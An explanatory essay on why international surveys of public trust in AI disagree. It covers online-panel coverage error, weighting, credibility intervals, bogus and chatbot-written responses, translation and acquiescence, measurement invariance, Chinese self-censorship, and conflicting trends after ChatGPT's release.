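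Headlines tend to omit this advice. The title of Ipsos's 2026 release on India refers simply to "71% Indians". Toward the end of the release, Ipsos India's chief executive, Suresh Ramalingam, notes that the views are those of a "higher socio economic class".

The Melbourne survey describes its samples as nationally representative in age, gender and region, with exceptions in a few countries. However, 51% of its respondents had a university education and only 2% had stopped at primary school, even though it covered India, Egypt and Nigeria. The European Survey Research Association has warned journalists that defenders of poor-quality polls misuse the word "representative". The Melbourne survey is much better than those polls, but the word can still mislead when a sample has too many graduates.

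Gillespie and colleagues found that graduates trusted AI more than other people did, and that the trust gap between emerging and advanced economies remained after they controlled for age and education. This rules out the simplest objection, that the emerging-economy samples were just younger and better educated. It doesn't rule out coverage error, because the data exclude people who are offline, such as a farmer without internet access. The analysis in effect compares online graduates in India with online graduates in Germany, and online non-graduates in the two countries with each other.

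### How large the error can be

The size of the error depends on how many people the survey misses and how much their views differ:

error = share missed × (view of those reached − view of those missed)

In a hypothetical country, 40% of people are online, and 75% of them expect AI to help. Of the 60% who are offline, only 35% expect help. The true national figure is 51%, because 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 35 = 51. A panel that perfectly represented the online population would still give 75%, 24 points too high. Interviewing ten times as many panel members would not reduce the error, since they would all come from the same 40%.

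Under the formula, leaving out offline people causes no error if they agree with online people about AI, however few people are online. If 95% are online, even a 40-point difference in views would shift the result by only 2 points. This is why opt-in panels are easier to defend in Sweden than in India.

A phone survey with a 3% response rate can still be accurate if the other 97% hold the same views as those who answered. But if the two groups differ by just 5 points, the result will be off by almost 5. Random dialing in Northern Europe is therefore less certain to produce a representative sample than face-to-face sampling in Southern Africa, and a good online panel in Northern Europe may do about as well as random dialing.

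### Were poorer countries ever enthusiastic?

The World Risk Poll has the best evidence on how online and offline people differ, because Gallup asked both groups the same question. The 2021 round covered 121 countries and territories. Answers differed greatly by region, but worldwide, 39% of people expected AI mostly to help, 28% expected it mostly to harm, and 30% had no opinion or didn't know (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *A Digital World*, 2022).

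| Region, 2021 | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Used the internet in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 57% | 13% | Over half |
| Northern and Western Europe | 48% | 27% | Over half |
| Southern Asia | 31% | 36% | 31% |
| Central and Western Africa | 30% | 37% | 27% |
| Southern Africa | 24% | 37% | Over half |
| Northern Africa | 23% | 33% | Over half |
| Eastern Africa | 22% | 51% | 29% |

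Eastern Asia was the most hopeful region and Eastern Africa the most fearful. Eastern Asia was also hopeful in the 2019 round, when only 11% of people there expected harm, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI, finds new Oxford study* (2020). Low-income countries as a group were less fearful than Eastern Africa. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* puts the share expecting harm in low-income countries at 35%, 7 points above the world figure.

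Online surveys since then have found the most enthusiasm in emerging economies. In the Melbourne survey, 57% of people in those countries trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Chinese respondents were hopeful in both surveys, although some may censor themselves. The puzzling differences between surveys are mainly in countries in Africa and Southern Asia.

Coverage error could produce this kind of reversal. In 2021, 44% of people with internet access expected AI mostly to help, compared with 28% of those without it. In three of the poorest regions, fewer than a third of people had been online in the past month, so an online survey there would miss most of the population, including the group less hopeful about AI. It would also miss many people who are unsure, since 38% of those without access had no opinion or didn't know, compared with 27% of those with access.

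However, a gap of that size is too small to explain the whole reversal. If the worldwide gap of 16 points also applied within Eastern Africa, where 29% of people had recently been online, about 33% of the region's internet users would have expected help and about 47% harm. A perfect online survey would have made Eastern Africa look less worried, but not enthusiastic. For half of its internet users to expect help, the gap would have to be about 39 points. Nobody has measured the gap between panel members and everyone else for this question, but it may well be larger than the one between people with and without internet access, because panels attract people who are comfortable online.

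The pattern across regions also suggests that something besides internet access affected how hopeful people were. More than half of people in Northern and Southern Africa had recently been online, but they were less hopeful than people in Southern Asia, where only 31% had been online.

In 2021, 67% of Finns and 62% of Japanese expected AI mostly to help, among the highest shares in the world. In the Melbourne survey three years later, fewer than 30% in either country were willing to trust it. Most people in these two rich countries are online, so an online panel misses too few of them to explain a difference this large. The difference must come mostly from something else, such as the different question or what people had learned about AI in the meantime.

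The two surveys differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. ChatGPT was released between them. Gallup asked about AI's effect on the country, while Gillespie and colleagues asked how willing people were to rely on it themselves. A Kenyan teacher could fear that AI will destroy jobs in her country and still trust a chatbot to check her spelling. Gillespie and colleagues covered only three African countries, Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. None of these is in Eastern Africa, so there is no online figure to compare with the region's 51%.

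Pew's 2025 survey is closer in time to the Melbourne survey. Pew interviewed Nigerians face to face, and at most 29% were mainly excited about AI, since Poushter and colleagues found no country above Israel's 29%. In the Melbourne survey, 79% of Nigerians were willing to trust AI. This large difference fits the idea that online samples exaggerate enthusiasm, but Pew's question is also much stricter.

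A better test would ask online and face-to-face samples in one country the same question at the same time. Ipsos came close in India in 2025, when it interviewed about 1,800 people face to face and 400 online within two weeks. Ipsos could estimate how much of India's apparent enthusiasm for AI depends on the interview method by comparing people from the two groups who belong to the same social class and live in towns of similar size.

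### What weighting can repair

Pollsters try to correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. The weight for each group is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If graduates are 20% of a country but 50% of the sample, each graduate counts as 0.4 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.6, so graduates make up 20% of the weighted sample.

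Weighting by education works if the non-graduates in the sample think like the non-graduates outside it, but on AI they probably don't. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 34% of people with no more than primary education expected AI mostly to help, compared with 43% of those in this group who had internet access. An online survey that gave the group exactly the right weight would still overstate its optimism by 9 points, because it would only reach the members who are online.

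Gallup uses a more elaborate method in China, where it surveyed 3,010 people through opt-in web panels in 2025, as it had done in 2023. It compares panel members with people from its earlier surveys in China, estimates how likely each type of person is to belong to a panel, and gives more weight to the types that rarely join. Gallup then adjusts the sample again for age, gender, education, region and whether people live in a city. This is better than quotas alone, but it depends on earlier surveys that grow out of date, and it can only use traits that Gallup measured in both the panels and those surveys.

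Heavy weighting also makes results less precise, because some people's answers count much more than others'. The design effect measures this loss as the factor by which weighting increases the variance of an estimate. In China it was 1.83, so the 3,010 interviews were about as informative as a simple random sample of 1,640.

*Making online polls more accurate* (2025) reviews statistical methods for reducing selection bias in online data, mainly for election forecasting, where pollsters can check their corrections against the election result. There is no official count of attitudes to AI, such as how many Indians are excited about it, so a pollster whose weights are wrong may repeat the same mistake for years.

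### Margins of error and credibility intervals

Ipsos accepts that it can't use a margin of error for online polls, because a margin of error requires a random sample. It publishes a credibility interval instead, which is plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for 1,000 people and 5.0 points for 500.

*Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), explains how a credibility interval differs from a margin of sampling error. To calculate a credibility interval, the pollster uses Bayesian statistics, choosing a model that links the sample to the population and then updating it with the survey answers. If a poll finds 47% with an interval of 3 points, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 44% and 50%, provided that the model is right. AAPOR doesn't object to the mathematics, but it is concerned that readers can't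 check the model and may take "plus or minus 3.5" to mean what it means for a random sample. It still urged caution in *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023).

Ipsos called AAPOR's criticism fair. It replied that all surveys suffer from bias, that it tries to correct for people who are missing or don't respond, and that the Bayesian approach is one of several possible experiments. This is a reasonable defense of using the method, but the published interval allows for little error in the correction. A simple random sample of about 780 people would give the same interval of 3.5 points, so Ipsos treats its 1,000 online interviews as only slightly less informative than random ones. In the invented country above, the panel's error was 24 points, about seven times the interval.

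Margins of error from random samples can also be too small. In Nigeria, Gallup interviewed 1,000 people face to face and published a margin of 4.5 points. That margin accounts for weighting, but not for neighbors' tendency to give similar answers, which makes ten interviews in one village less informative than ten in different villages. If answers were as similar as Gallup assumes in an illustration, the Nigerian margin would grow to about 6.3 points. Neither margin accounts for people in the parts of the country that Gallup left out.

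### Careless, bogus and machine-generated answers

Online surveys also collect bogus answers. Some people click through quickly to earn the reward. Others lie about who they are to qualify, or take the same survey several times. In 2020, Pew Research Center estimated that 4% to 7% of respondents from American opt-in sources were bogus, compared with about 1% in panels recruited by address. In a later Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to have a license to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true share is practically zero.

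Pew found that bogus respondents tend to say yes and to approve of things, which pushes some results in one direction, whereas random answers would mostly blur them. If 5% of a sample agreed with every statement and 33% of the real respondents said AI makes them excited, the published figure would be about 36%. The share who say they are nervous would also rise, so this error is more likely to affect the Ipsos pair of statements than Pew's question, which has no statement to agree with.

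Pollsters have standard checks for fake or careless responses. In its Chinese web survey, Gallup checks devices for duplicates and bots, and looks for people who choose the same answer down a long list or say "don't know" too often. It also flags anyone who finishes in less than a third of the median time, and replaces the interview if there are other problems. In face-to-face surveys, interviewers can invent answers to avoid a long walk, so Gallup's local partners accompany them, contact respondents again or review recordings.

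Language models make the online checks less reliable, since a chatbot can read the questions, answer at a plausible speed and write a sensible comment. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes experiments on respondents who use these models. The researchers recorded typing, mouse movements, timing and switches between browser tabs, and compared machine-written answers with human ones. They also tested whether asking people not to use AI made a difference, and studied the behavior of browser agents, which can fill in a survey on their own. They recommend giving explicit instructions about AI, asking people whether they used it, tracking keystrokes and adding open-ended attention checks.

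*The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) checked four survey datasets manually and with software that looks for machine-written text, and compared the results before and after removing suspicious answers. It found that the software had limits and concluded that people still need to read the answers. Reading them is practical for a survey of a few hundred programmers, but much harder for a survey of 48,000 people in dozens of languages.

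Surveys about AI are especially exposed to this problem. Most of their questions ask people to click on an option, which leaves no text for a detector or a human reader to examine. Someone who hands a survey to a chatbot is also an AI user, and probably likes the technology more than most people do. If she lets the chatbot choose the answers, the pollster may record the chatbot's output instead of her opinion of AI. The resulting errors could affect the trust figures and inflate reports of AI use.

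## Whether answers mean the same in different countries

Even if pollsters surveyed a perfectly representative sample in every country, their percentages might not be comparable. People in India and Japan, for example, read the questions in different languages. They may also differ in how readily they agree with a statement and in which point on a scale they choose to express the same feeling. In some countries, people may fear giving a politically unwelcome answer. Any of these differences can create a gap in the results between countries whose people think alike, or hide a real difference of opinion.

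### Translation

The Melbourne team used back-translation to check its questionnaires. One professional translator translated the English version into the local language, and another translated it back into English. Researchers can then compare the two English texts for changes in meaning, such as "rely on" coming back as "obey".

Back-translation is better at catching wrong meanings than differences in tone. A German translator could render "excited" as "aufgeregt", which can also mean nervous, or as "begeistert", which is closer to "enthusiastic". A second translator might turn either word back into "excited", so both versions would pass, although Germans could answer them very differently. Gillespie and colleagues also let people take the survey in English if they preferred, so people within one country may have answered differently worded questions.

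A carefully translated scale can still contain an item that works badly. For *GAAIS-J*, Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) translated a scale of general attitudes toward AI into Japanese, back-translated it and asked experts to review it. When 3,689 Japanese people answered it, one item was so weakly related to the rest that the researchers dropped it. Researchers can't detect this problem in a poll with a single question about trust, because there are no other items to compare it with.

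### Agreeing with everything

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. The Ipsos statements on nervousness and excitement are useful for detecting it, because someone who agrees with everything will agree with both. The table shows the 2026 results and the lowest and highest possible shares of people who agreed with both, given the totals for each statement.

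| Country | Nervous | Excited | Excited minus nervous | Possible share agreeing with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 63% | 79% | +16 | 42% to 63% |
| Japan | 31% | 47% | +16 | 0% to 31% |
| United States | 64% | 33% | −31 | 0% to 33% |
| Britain | 62% | 29% | −33 | 0% to 29% |

Both Indian figures are 32 points higher than the Japanese ones, so the balance between anxiety and enthusiasm is the same in both countries, as we would expect if Indians and Japanese felt alike about AI but Indians were more inclined to agree with survey statements. Someone who saw only one column would conclude either that Indians are twice as anxious about AI as the Japanese or that they are far keener on it.

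Ipsos (2026) instead treats the Indian answers as real ambivalence, and describes affluent online Indians as combining "optimism with awareness, trust with skepticism". This is also plausible, since a programmer in Bangalore may enjoy using a coding tool and still fear that it will replace her.

Further questions could show whether the Indians who agreed with both statements are ambivalent or acquiescent. If they are ambivalent, they should be able to name particular benefits and harms, and most should disagree that AI products leave them calm. If they are acquiescent, many would agree both that AI products make them nervous and that AI products leave them calm. They would also agree unusually often with statements unrelated to AI.

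A rough calculation suggests that acquiescence is not the whole explanation. Suppose that a share *a* of people agree with every statement and everyone else answers truthfully:

share agreeing = a + (1 − a) × true share

If Indians really felt as the Japanese say they do, the share of Indian respondents who agree with any statement (*a*) would have to be 46% to produce India's figure for nervousness and 60% for excitement. It is hard to believe that half of the sample would agree with anything. If *a* were 20%, the true Indian figures would be 54% nervous and 74% excited, still far above Japan's. However, the Japanese may be unusually reluctant to agree, in which case a smaller *a* would be enough to explain the gap. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) compares agreement with eight Ipsos statements from 2025, including those on excitement and nervousness, and Japan's rates are consistently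 among the lowest.

The Melbourne survey's scales for worry and excitement are a better test because respondents don't have to agree or disagree with a statement. In Japan, 70% were at least moderately worried and only 37% were at least moderately excited. Average worry was 3.1 out of 5 in Japan and 2.8 in India, whereas Indians were more nervous than Japanese people in the Ipsos survey. "Worried" is not quite the same as "nervous", and the surveys were more than a year apart, but a good part of Indians' greater nervousness probably comes from the Ipsos survey's agree-or-disagree format. Their greater enthusiasm seems more reliable, since they were also the most optimistic of the 47 publics in the Melbourne survey.

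Subtracting one Ipsos percentage from the other doesn't make countries' answers fully comparable. The subtraction puts Japan level with India, but nearly twice as many Japanese respondents were worried as excited in the Melbourne survey by Gillespie and colleagues.

The contrast between India and the United States is more consistent across surveys. Pew asks people whether they feel more concerned or more excited about AI, and Poushter and colleagues found that the concerned outnumbered the excited by 3 percentage points in India and 40 in the United States. India's balance was therefore 37 points more favorable, compared with 47 in the Ipsos survey. Pew also interviewed Indians who are not online, so neither Ipsos's question format nor its omission of offline Indians can easily explain why Indians appear more positive than Americans.

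Ipsos could narrow down the explanations using the answers it already has, by publishing the share of people in each country who agreed with both statements and showing whether the same people also agreed with most of the others. In a new survey, it could give a random half of the sample a statement with "make me nervous" and the other half the same statement with "leave me calm". If acquiescence adds 10 points to each figure, subtracting one figure from the other removes those points. However, true opposites are hard to find. In the Japanese scale that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, positive and negative attitudes formed two separate factors, so a person who rejects a negative statement about AI does not necessarily feel positive about AI.

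### Middle and extreme answers

People also use rating scales differently even when the questions don't ask whether they agree with a statement. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales among East Asian and North American Students*, compared high-school students' answers to 57 seven-point items. Students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than those in Canada and the United States, and the Americans chose the ends of the scale most often. But the differences were small and did not change how the countries' average answers compared.

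How a habit of choosing the midpoint affects a published percentage depends on which answers the pollster counts. Edelman counts people as trusting AI only if they answer above the midpoint, so a mildly trusting person who chooses the midpoint out of habit is left out. The Melbourne survey's count of worried people includes the midpoint, "moderately". The same habit would therefore lower a country's trust in Edelman's survey and raise its worry in the Melbourne one. It can't be the main reason for Japan's high figure for worry, though, because excitement would have been high too.

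People in some countries rate both the benefits and the risks of AI highly, while people in others rate both lower. On the Melbourne survey's five-point scales, Colombians averaged 3.9 for the expected benefits of AI and 3.8 for concern about its risks, while the Japanese averaged 3.1 for both. Colombians may expect more good and more harm from AI than the Japanese do, or they may just choose higher numbers. Nigerians averaged 4.1 for benefits and 3.2 for risks, a gap that is much harder to explain by a habit of choosing high numbers.

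### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a formal test for these problems. A set of questions has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in each country. The test treats trust as a quantity that nobody can observe directly, and each answer as a combination of trust and other influences:

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The loading is how much the answer changes when trust rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer's starting level, so it includes the effect of a translation with a stronger tone or a national habit of choosing high numbers. The error is everything else that affects one person's answer. Researchers then add requirements one at a time.

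| Requirement | What it means | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure | The same items belong together in each country | Whether people have the same general idea of trust |
| Same loadings | A rise in trust moves each answer equally far | Changes over time, and links between trust and other things |
| Same intercepts | Equally trusting people give the same answers on average | National averages |

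Suppose people in two countries have the same average trust, 4, and the loading is 0.8 in both. In the first country the intercept is 0.8, so the average answer is 0.8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.0. In the second the intercept is 1.4, so the average answer is 1.4 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.6. People in the second country appear to trust AI more, although average trust is the same in both. This artificial gap of 0.6 points is as large as the gap between the United States (3.8) and Brazil (4.4) on the Melbourne trust scale.

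Unequal intercepts cancel out of a trend, as any constant error does, but unequal loadings distort comparisons of trends between countries. A one-unit fall in trust would lower the average answer by 0.8 in a country with a loading of 0.8, but by only 0.4 in a country with a loading of 0.4.

To run the test, researchers fit the model with few restrictions, then force the loadings to be equal across groups, and then the intercepts. If the model fits the answers much worse after one of these steps, that kind of equality probably doesn't hold. Researchers commonly measure fit with the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, and count a drop of more than 0.01 as failure. *Adaptation and Psychometric Properties of an Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence Scale (AIAS-4)* applies the test to male and female nurses in Peru. The index was 0.995 after the researchers made the intercepts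 equal, a drop of 0.005, so the male and female nurses' scores can be compared.

### Who has tested AI questions across countries

Few researchers have run this test between countries. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct answer in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*. They developed a 22-item scale of trust in generative AI, with items ranging from "The AI is reliable" to "AI is my close friend", and gave it to 700 people in China and 726 in the United States, all from online panels. The structure and the loadings matched, but some intercepts didn't, even though the team had back-translated and piloted the questionnaire. Chinese and American respondents with equal trust therefore tended to give different answers to some items. The researchers let the intercepts of those items differ between the countries and kept the others equal, which allows a cautious comparison.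 A simple average of all the answers would not adjust for this difference.

Most other studies cover only one country. *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested a Chinese scale across genders and academic disciplines among 920 students. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, of which only 10.4% compared several countries. Researchers can't compare countries by collecting scores from separate national studies, because scales with the same name often differ in content. *Contemporary AI attitude scale research* (Olpak, 2026), a review of 51 studies of such scales, describes one two-part scale that measured positive and negative attitudes and another that measured AI's effect on the workforce and its clinical benefits.

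The large commercial surveys publish no test of measurement invariance. Edelman's headline figure comes from a single question, which is too few to run one. Gillespie and colleagues have seven trust items from 47 countries, enough to run the test, but they don't report doing so. They do report that the items in each of their scales are consistent with one another, but a scale can be highly consistent in two countries even if people with the same level of trust score differently on it. They also fitted one model of what drives trust to the pooled answers of 46,524 people, which assumes that the questions work the same way in every country.

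Large polls can be used to test whether answers mean the same in different countries. *The Water Insecurity Experiences (WISE) Scales* reports such a test, using questions about water shortages that Gallup asked 4,928 people in Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Uganda and the United States. The questions met or came close to the usual standards for equal structure and equal intercepts. But running short of water is more concrete than trusting AI, so attitude questions may well do worse.

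A study of trust in scientists gives a better idea of how much the failure might matter for AI rankings. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalyzed the answers of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions to 12 items about scientists. Again, the structure and loadings held but the intercepts did not. They used alignment, a method that looks for the national averages that require the fewest large differences in how items work. It gave acceptable results for only two of the four aspects of trustworthiness. With alignment, 62 of the 68 places changed rank compared with the original scores, by a median of three positions and at most 15.

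Most of that reshuffling came from dropping the other two aspects, not from the correction itself. When Yang and Ma compared corrected and uncorrected scores for the same two aspects, 36 places changed rank, but the median change was one position, so the broad order hardly changed. If AI scales behave similarly, Britain's 3.9 and America's 3.8 on the Melbourne trust scale are too close to rank, but the gap between Nigeria (5.3) and Finland (3.2) is probably too wide for differences in intercepts alone to explain.

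Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply the test. As Yang and Ma recount, Welzel and colleagues argue that the worry is overstated and valid comparisons are possible with imperfect questions. Meuleman and colleagues reply that unequal measurement can distort averages, rankings and correlations in ways that look like real differences. A national trust score that predicts later behavior is useful for forecasting even if it fails the test. But if a score that fails the test also fails to predict behavior, the reason could be either that trust doesn't matter or that the score measures it poorly.

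### Anchoring vignettes

Pollsters can also measure differences in how people use a scale and correct for them. They do this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. For example, a vignette might describe Maria, who asks a chatbot about her medicines and always checks the answer with a pharmacist. Suppose Indians rate Maria's trust in AI at 6 out of 7 on average and the Japanese rate it at 4. The corrected scores then treat an Indian who rates herself 6 and a Japanese man who rates himself 4 as equally trusting, because both have placed themselves level with Maria.

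Correcting for differences in how groups use a response scale can reverse a survey result. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) compared how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents, but their ratings were lower than the Mexican ratings after the researchers used vignettes to adjust for how each group used the scale.

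The vignette method depends on people judging Maria by the standard they apply to themselves, and on people in every country understanding her story the same way. Checking an AI's answer with a pharmacist might suggest deep distrust of AI where pharmacists are scarce, but ordinary care elsewhere. Vignettes also take up interview time, although a pollster could give them to only a random part of each sample.

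### Self-censorship in China

Vignettes don't help when people are afraid to say what they think. The Chinese government promotes AI as a national priority, so a respondent there might worry that criticizing AI will sound like criticizing the government.

Researchers have measured this kind of fear with list experiments. They show a random half of the sample three harmless statements and ask each person only how many they agree with. The other half sees the same three statements plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed their own answer to it.

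Two studies that compared direct questions with list experiments in China found substantial self-censorship about politics. *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) reports an online survey in which direct questions overstated support for the regime by 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points on four measures. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) reports support for the Communist Party above 90% with direct questions and between 50% and 70% with lists. Even the lower figures may be too high, since some people may not trust the list format either.

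These experiments were about the regime, and people are probably more candid about chatbots. But even if answers about AI were inflated by as much, trust would still be higher in China than in the West. Subtracting 26.5 points from the 87% of Chinese respondents who told Edelman they trusted AI leaves about 60%, nearly twice the 32% of Americans who did.

Much of Chinese respondents' enthusiasm also seems to be real. In the Melbourne survey, over 80% of them felt excited about AI, but 43% said it worried them. Their average willingness to rely on AI fell from 5.3 out of 7 in late 2022 to 4.9 two years later, which we would not expect if they were only repeating the official view. In South Korea, where people can criticize their government freely, only 16% were mainly concerned about AI, according to Pew Research Center. So people can have little worry about AI without censorship, and economic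 or institutional differences may explain more.

Answers to questions about the state's performance deserve more suspicion. In the Melbourne survey, Chinese respondents rated the adequacy of current AI laws and safeguards at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 3.4 in the United States. Fear of criticizing the government could have raised the Chinese rating, but Indians gave an even higher one, 5.3. A list experiment with a statement such as "The government does too little to control AI" would be a cheap way to test whether fear affected the Chinese answers.

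### The country average is not a world figure

Ipsos's headline numbers are often country averages, which count each country equally whatever its population. In India 63% of respondents are nervous and in Japan 31% are, so the country average is (63 + 31) / 2 = 47%. But India has about 12 times as many people as Japan. If both samples represented their whole populations, the share of all Indians and Japanese who are nervous would be (12 × 63 + 31) / 13, or about 61%. The Indian sample covers only affluent people who are online, so the 61% figure doesn't represent the two populations either.

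The Melbourne survey's figure of 46% willing to trust AI works in the same way, because Gillespie and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people in every country. They covered 17 emerging economies, where 57% trusted AI, and 30 advanced ones, where 39% did:

(17 × 57 + 30 × 39) / 47 ≈ 46%

More than half of the people in those 47 countries live in India and China, where 76% and 68% of respondents trusted AI. Weighting by population would raise the overall share who trust AI to roughly 60%. The claim that most people in the world are wary of AI therefore depends on weighting every country equally, so that Estonia counts as much as India. Equal weighting is reasonable for describing a typical country in the survey, but not for estimating what most people think.

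The average can also move when Ipsos changes its list of countries. If 30 countries average 50% and Ipsos adds two where the figure is 80%, the average rises to about 52% without anyone changing their mind.

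## Whether trust is rising or falling

Surveys seem to show public trust in AI moving in opposite directions. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in most of 17 countries trusted AI less and worried about it more in late 2024 than in late 2022. Edelman found that trust was higher in October 2025 than in November 2023 in all five countries it surveyed. The New Zealand edition of Ipsos's latest AI Monitor (2026) describes a sudden shift in attitudes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT's release, and little change since.

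### What each survey found

The Melbourne results worsened on almost every measure. The share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who considered them trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. Worry rose from 49% to 62%, with increases in 15 of the 17 countries. But in South Korea, the share of people excited about AI had risen from 57% to 75% by 2024, and average worry in China fell slightly.

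The share of people who thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks fell from 50% to 41% overall, from 72% to 55% in India and from 71% to 44% in Brazil. The average answer in Brazil, however, fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. A Brazilian who moved from "benefits slightly outweigh the risks" to seeing them as balanced was no longer included in that share, although her opinion had changed by a single step. In most countries people expected about as many benefits as before, while concern about the risks rose in nine countries.

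Ipsos reports that nervousness about AI products rose by about 13 points between 2022 and 2023, to 52%. It was 52% again in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and 50% in 2026. Ipsos also asks whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. *Ipsos longitudinal data* (2026), an extract from Stanford's previous AI Index, reports that an average of 52% agreed in 2022 and 55% in 2024 across 26 countries. The balance of benefits and harms improved in one survey and worsened in another over nearly the same period.

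### How large a change has to be

Some of these differences could be due to chance. Each survey is a repeated cross-section, so a change between two waves includes the sampling error of both. For simple random samples, the margin of error for a change is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving a particular answer in each wave, n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. If both shares are near 50%, the margin is about 4.4 points for two samples of 1,000 and 6.2 points for two samples of 500. A single sample of 1,000 has a margin of 3.1 points, so a reader who applies that figure to a change between waves will mistake too many small differences for real changes.

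If Edelman also surveyed about 1,000 people per country in 2023, the 2-point rise in the United States is within its margin of error of 4.1 points and so is consistent with no change. The 6-point rise in Germany is slightly above its margin of 4.2 points, and the other three rises are well above theirs.

Gillespie and colleagues used a stricter standard, reporting a change only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 1,000 times. Their trend covers three of the four types of AI, which leaves about 750 people per country in 2024. With samples that size, a share near 50% would have to move by about 8.5 points to meet the standard. Brazil's fell by 27 points, so chance can't explain why Brazil appears to move in opposite directions in the two surveys.

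The formula assumes random samples, which opt-in panels are not. A panel can produce a false trend if the kind of people in it changes:

false change = change in a group's share of the sample × difference in views

If keen users of technology grew from 30% to 40% of a panel, and they trusted AI 30 points more than everyone else, measured trust would rise by 3 points without anyone changing their mind. This effect could account for Edelman's 14-point rise in Brazil only if their share grew by 47 points, which is hard to believe. But a change in the panel could easily move measured trust by 2 or 3 points.

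Even a precise estimate of the change in trust gives only the net result. If 20% of a country's people began to trust AI and 18% stopped trusting it, the survey would show only a 2-point rise. Researchers would have to interview the same people again to find that 38% had changed their minds.

### Are the countries different?

The choice of countries doesn't explain why Edelman and the Melbourne team disagree, because all five of Edelman's countries are among the 17.

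| Country | Willingness to rely on AI, late 2022 to late 2024 (out of 7) | Trust in AI, November 2023 to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.0 to 4.4 | 53% to 67% |
| China | 5.3 to 4.9 | 78% to 87% |
| Germany | 4.2 to 3.6 | 33% to 39% |
| Britain | 4.1 to 3.7 | 26% to 36% |
| United States | 4.2 to 3.9 | 30% to 32% |

Gillespie and colleagues found that trust fell in all five of these countries, while Edelman found that it rose in all of them. Brazil had one of the two largest falls and the largest rise, and the United States had the smallest fall and the smallest rise. We would expect roughly this pattern if trust fell after 2022 and then partly recovered, but five countries are too few to establish it.

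Ipsos has changed its list of countries over the years, but the comparison between 2022 and 2024 uses the same 26 in both.

### Did the surveys start on different sides of ChatGPT?

The Melbourne team collected its first answers just before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Edelman's series starts a year later. Both could be right if trust fell sharply in 2023 and then recovered. Suppose 52% of people trusted AI in late 2022, 38% in late 2023, 43% in late 2024 and 48% in late 2025. The Melbourne team would have found a fall of 9 points between 2022 and 2024, and Edelman a rise of 10 between 2023 and 2025.

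There is good evidence for the jump in nervousness that Ipsos found between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Pew Research Center found a similar rise in the United States, where 38% of people were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, 52% in the summer of 2023, and 50% in June 2025. Pew uses a randomly recruited panel and had about 11,000 respondents in each of the first two surveys, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance or the makeup of an opt-in panel. Outside the United States, the survey by Poushter and colleagues provides only one measurement, from 2025.

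Pew's December survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when most Americans had probably never used it. The large rise in concern came over the following months. During that time people were both trying chatbots and reading about cheating in schools, lost jobs and AI researchers' warnings of catastrophe, so the surveys can't separate the effect of the product from the effect of the news about it.

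Evidence for a recovery is weaker. The share of people in the Ipsos survey who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 4 points in 2025, but nervousness rose too, according to Stanford HAI. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) reports a wave between the two in the table, with trust in AI at 72% in China and 32% in the United States. Trust therefore did not rise steadily in either country. In China it went from 78% to 72% and then to 87%, while in the United States it went from 30% to 32% and stayed there.

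The 15-point rise in China is suspiciously large for about a year, and it coincided with a change of survey. The first two figures come from Edelman's annual Trust Barometer, a general survey of trust in institutions, and the last comes from a separate poll about AI. People may answer differently after a series of questions about AI than after questions about governments and newspapers. This can't be the only explanation, since it would have to affect Chinese respondents and not Americans, but it makes Edelman's rises less certain than the margins of error suggest. Edelman could check for this effect by publishing the middle figures for Brazil, Germany and Britain alongside the other two.

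### Did people judge different things?

The surveys also measure different things, and the results don't always change together. In Japan, Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21%, while the average rating of AI's trustworthiness fell only from 4.5 to 4.4 out of 7. Japanese people seem to have become much more reluctant to depend on AI without deciding that it worked much worse. A survey that measured only whether people thought AI was reliable would have missed most of this change.

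Whether Edelman's results show trust rising or falling depends on what people are asked to trust. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that, according to the Trust Barometer, trust in technology companies fell by 3 points worldwide going into 2026, though it rose in a few countries, including China.

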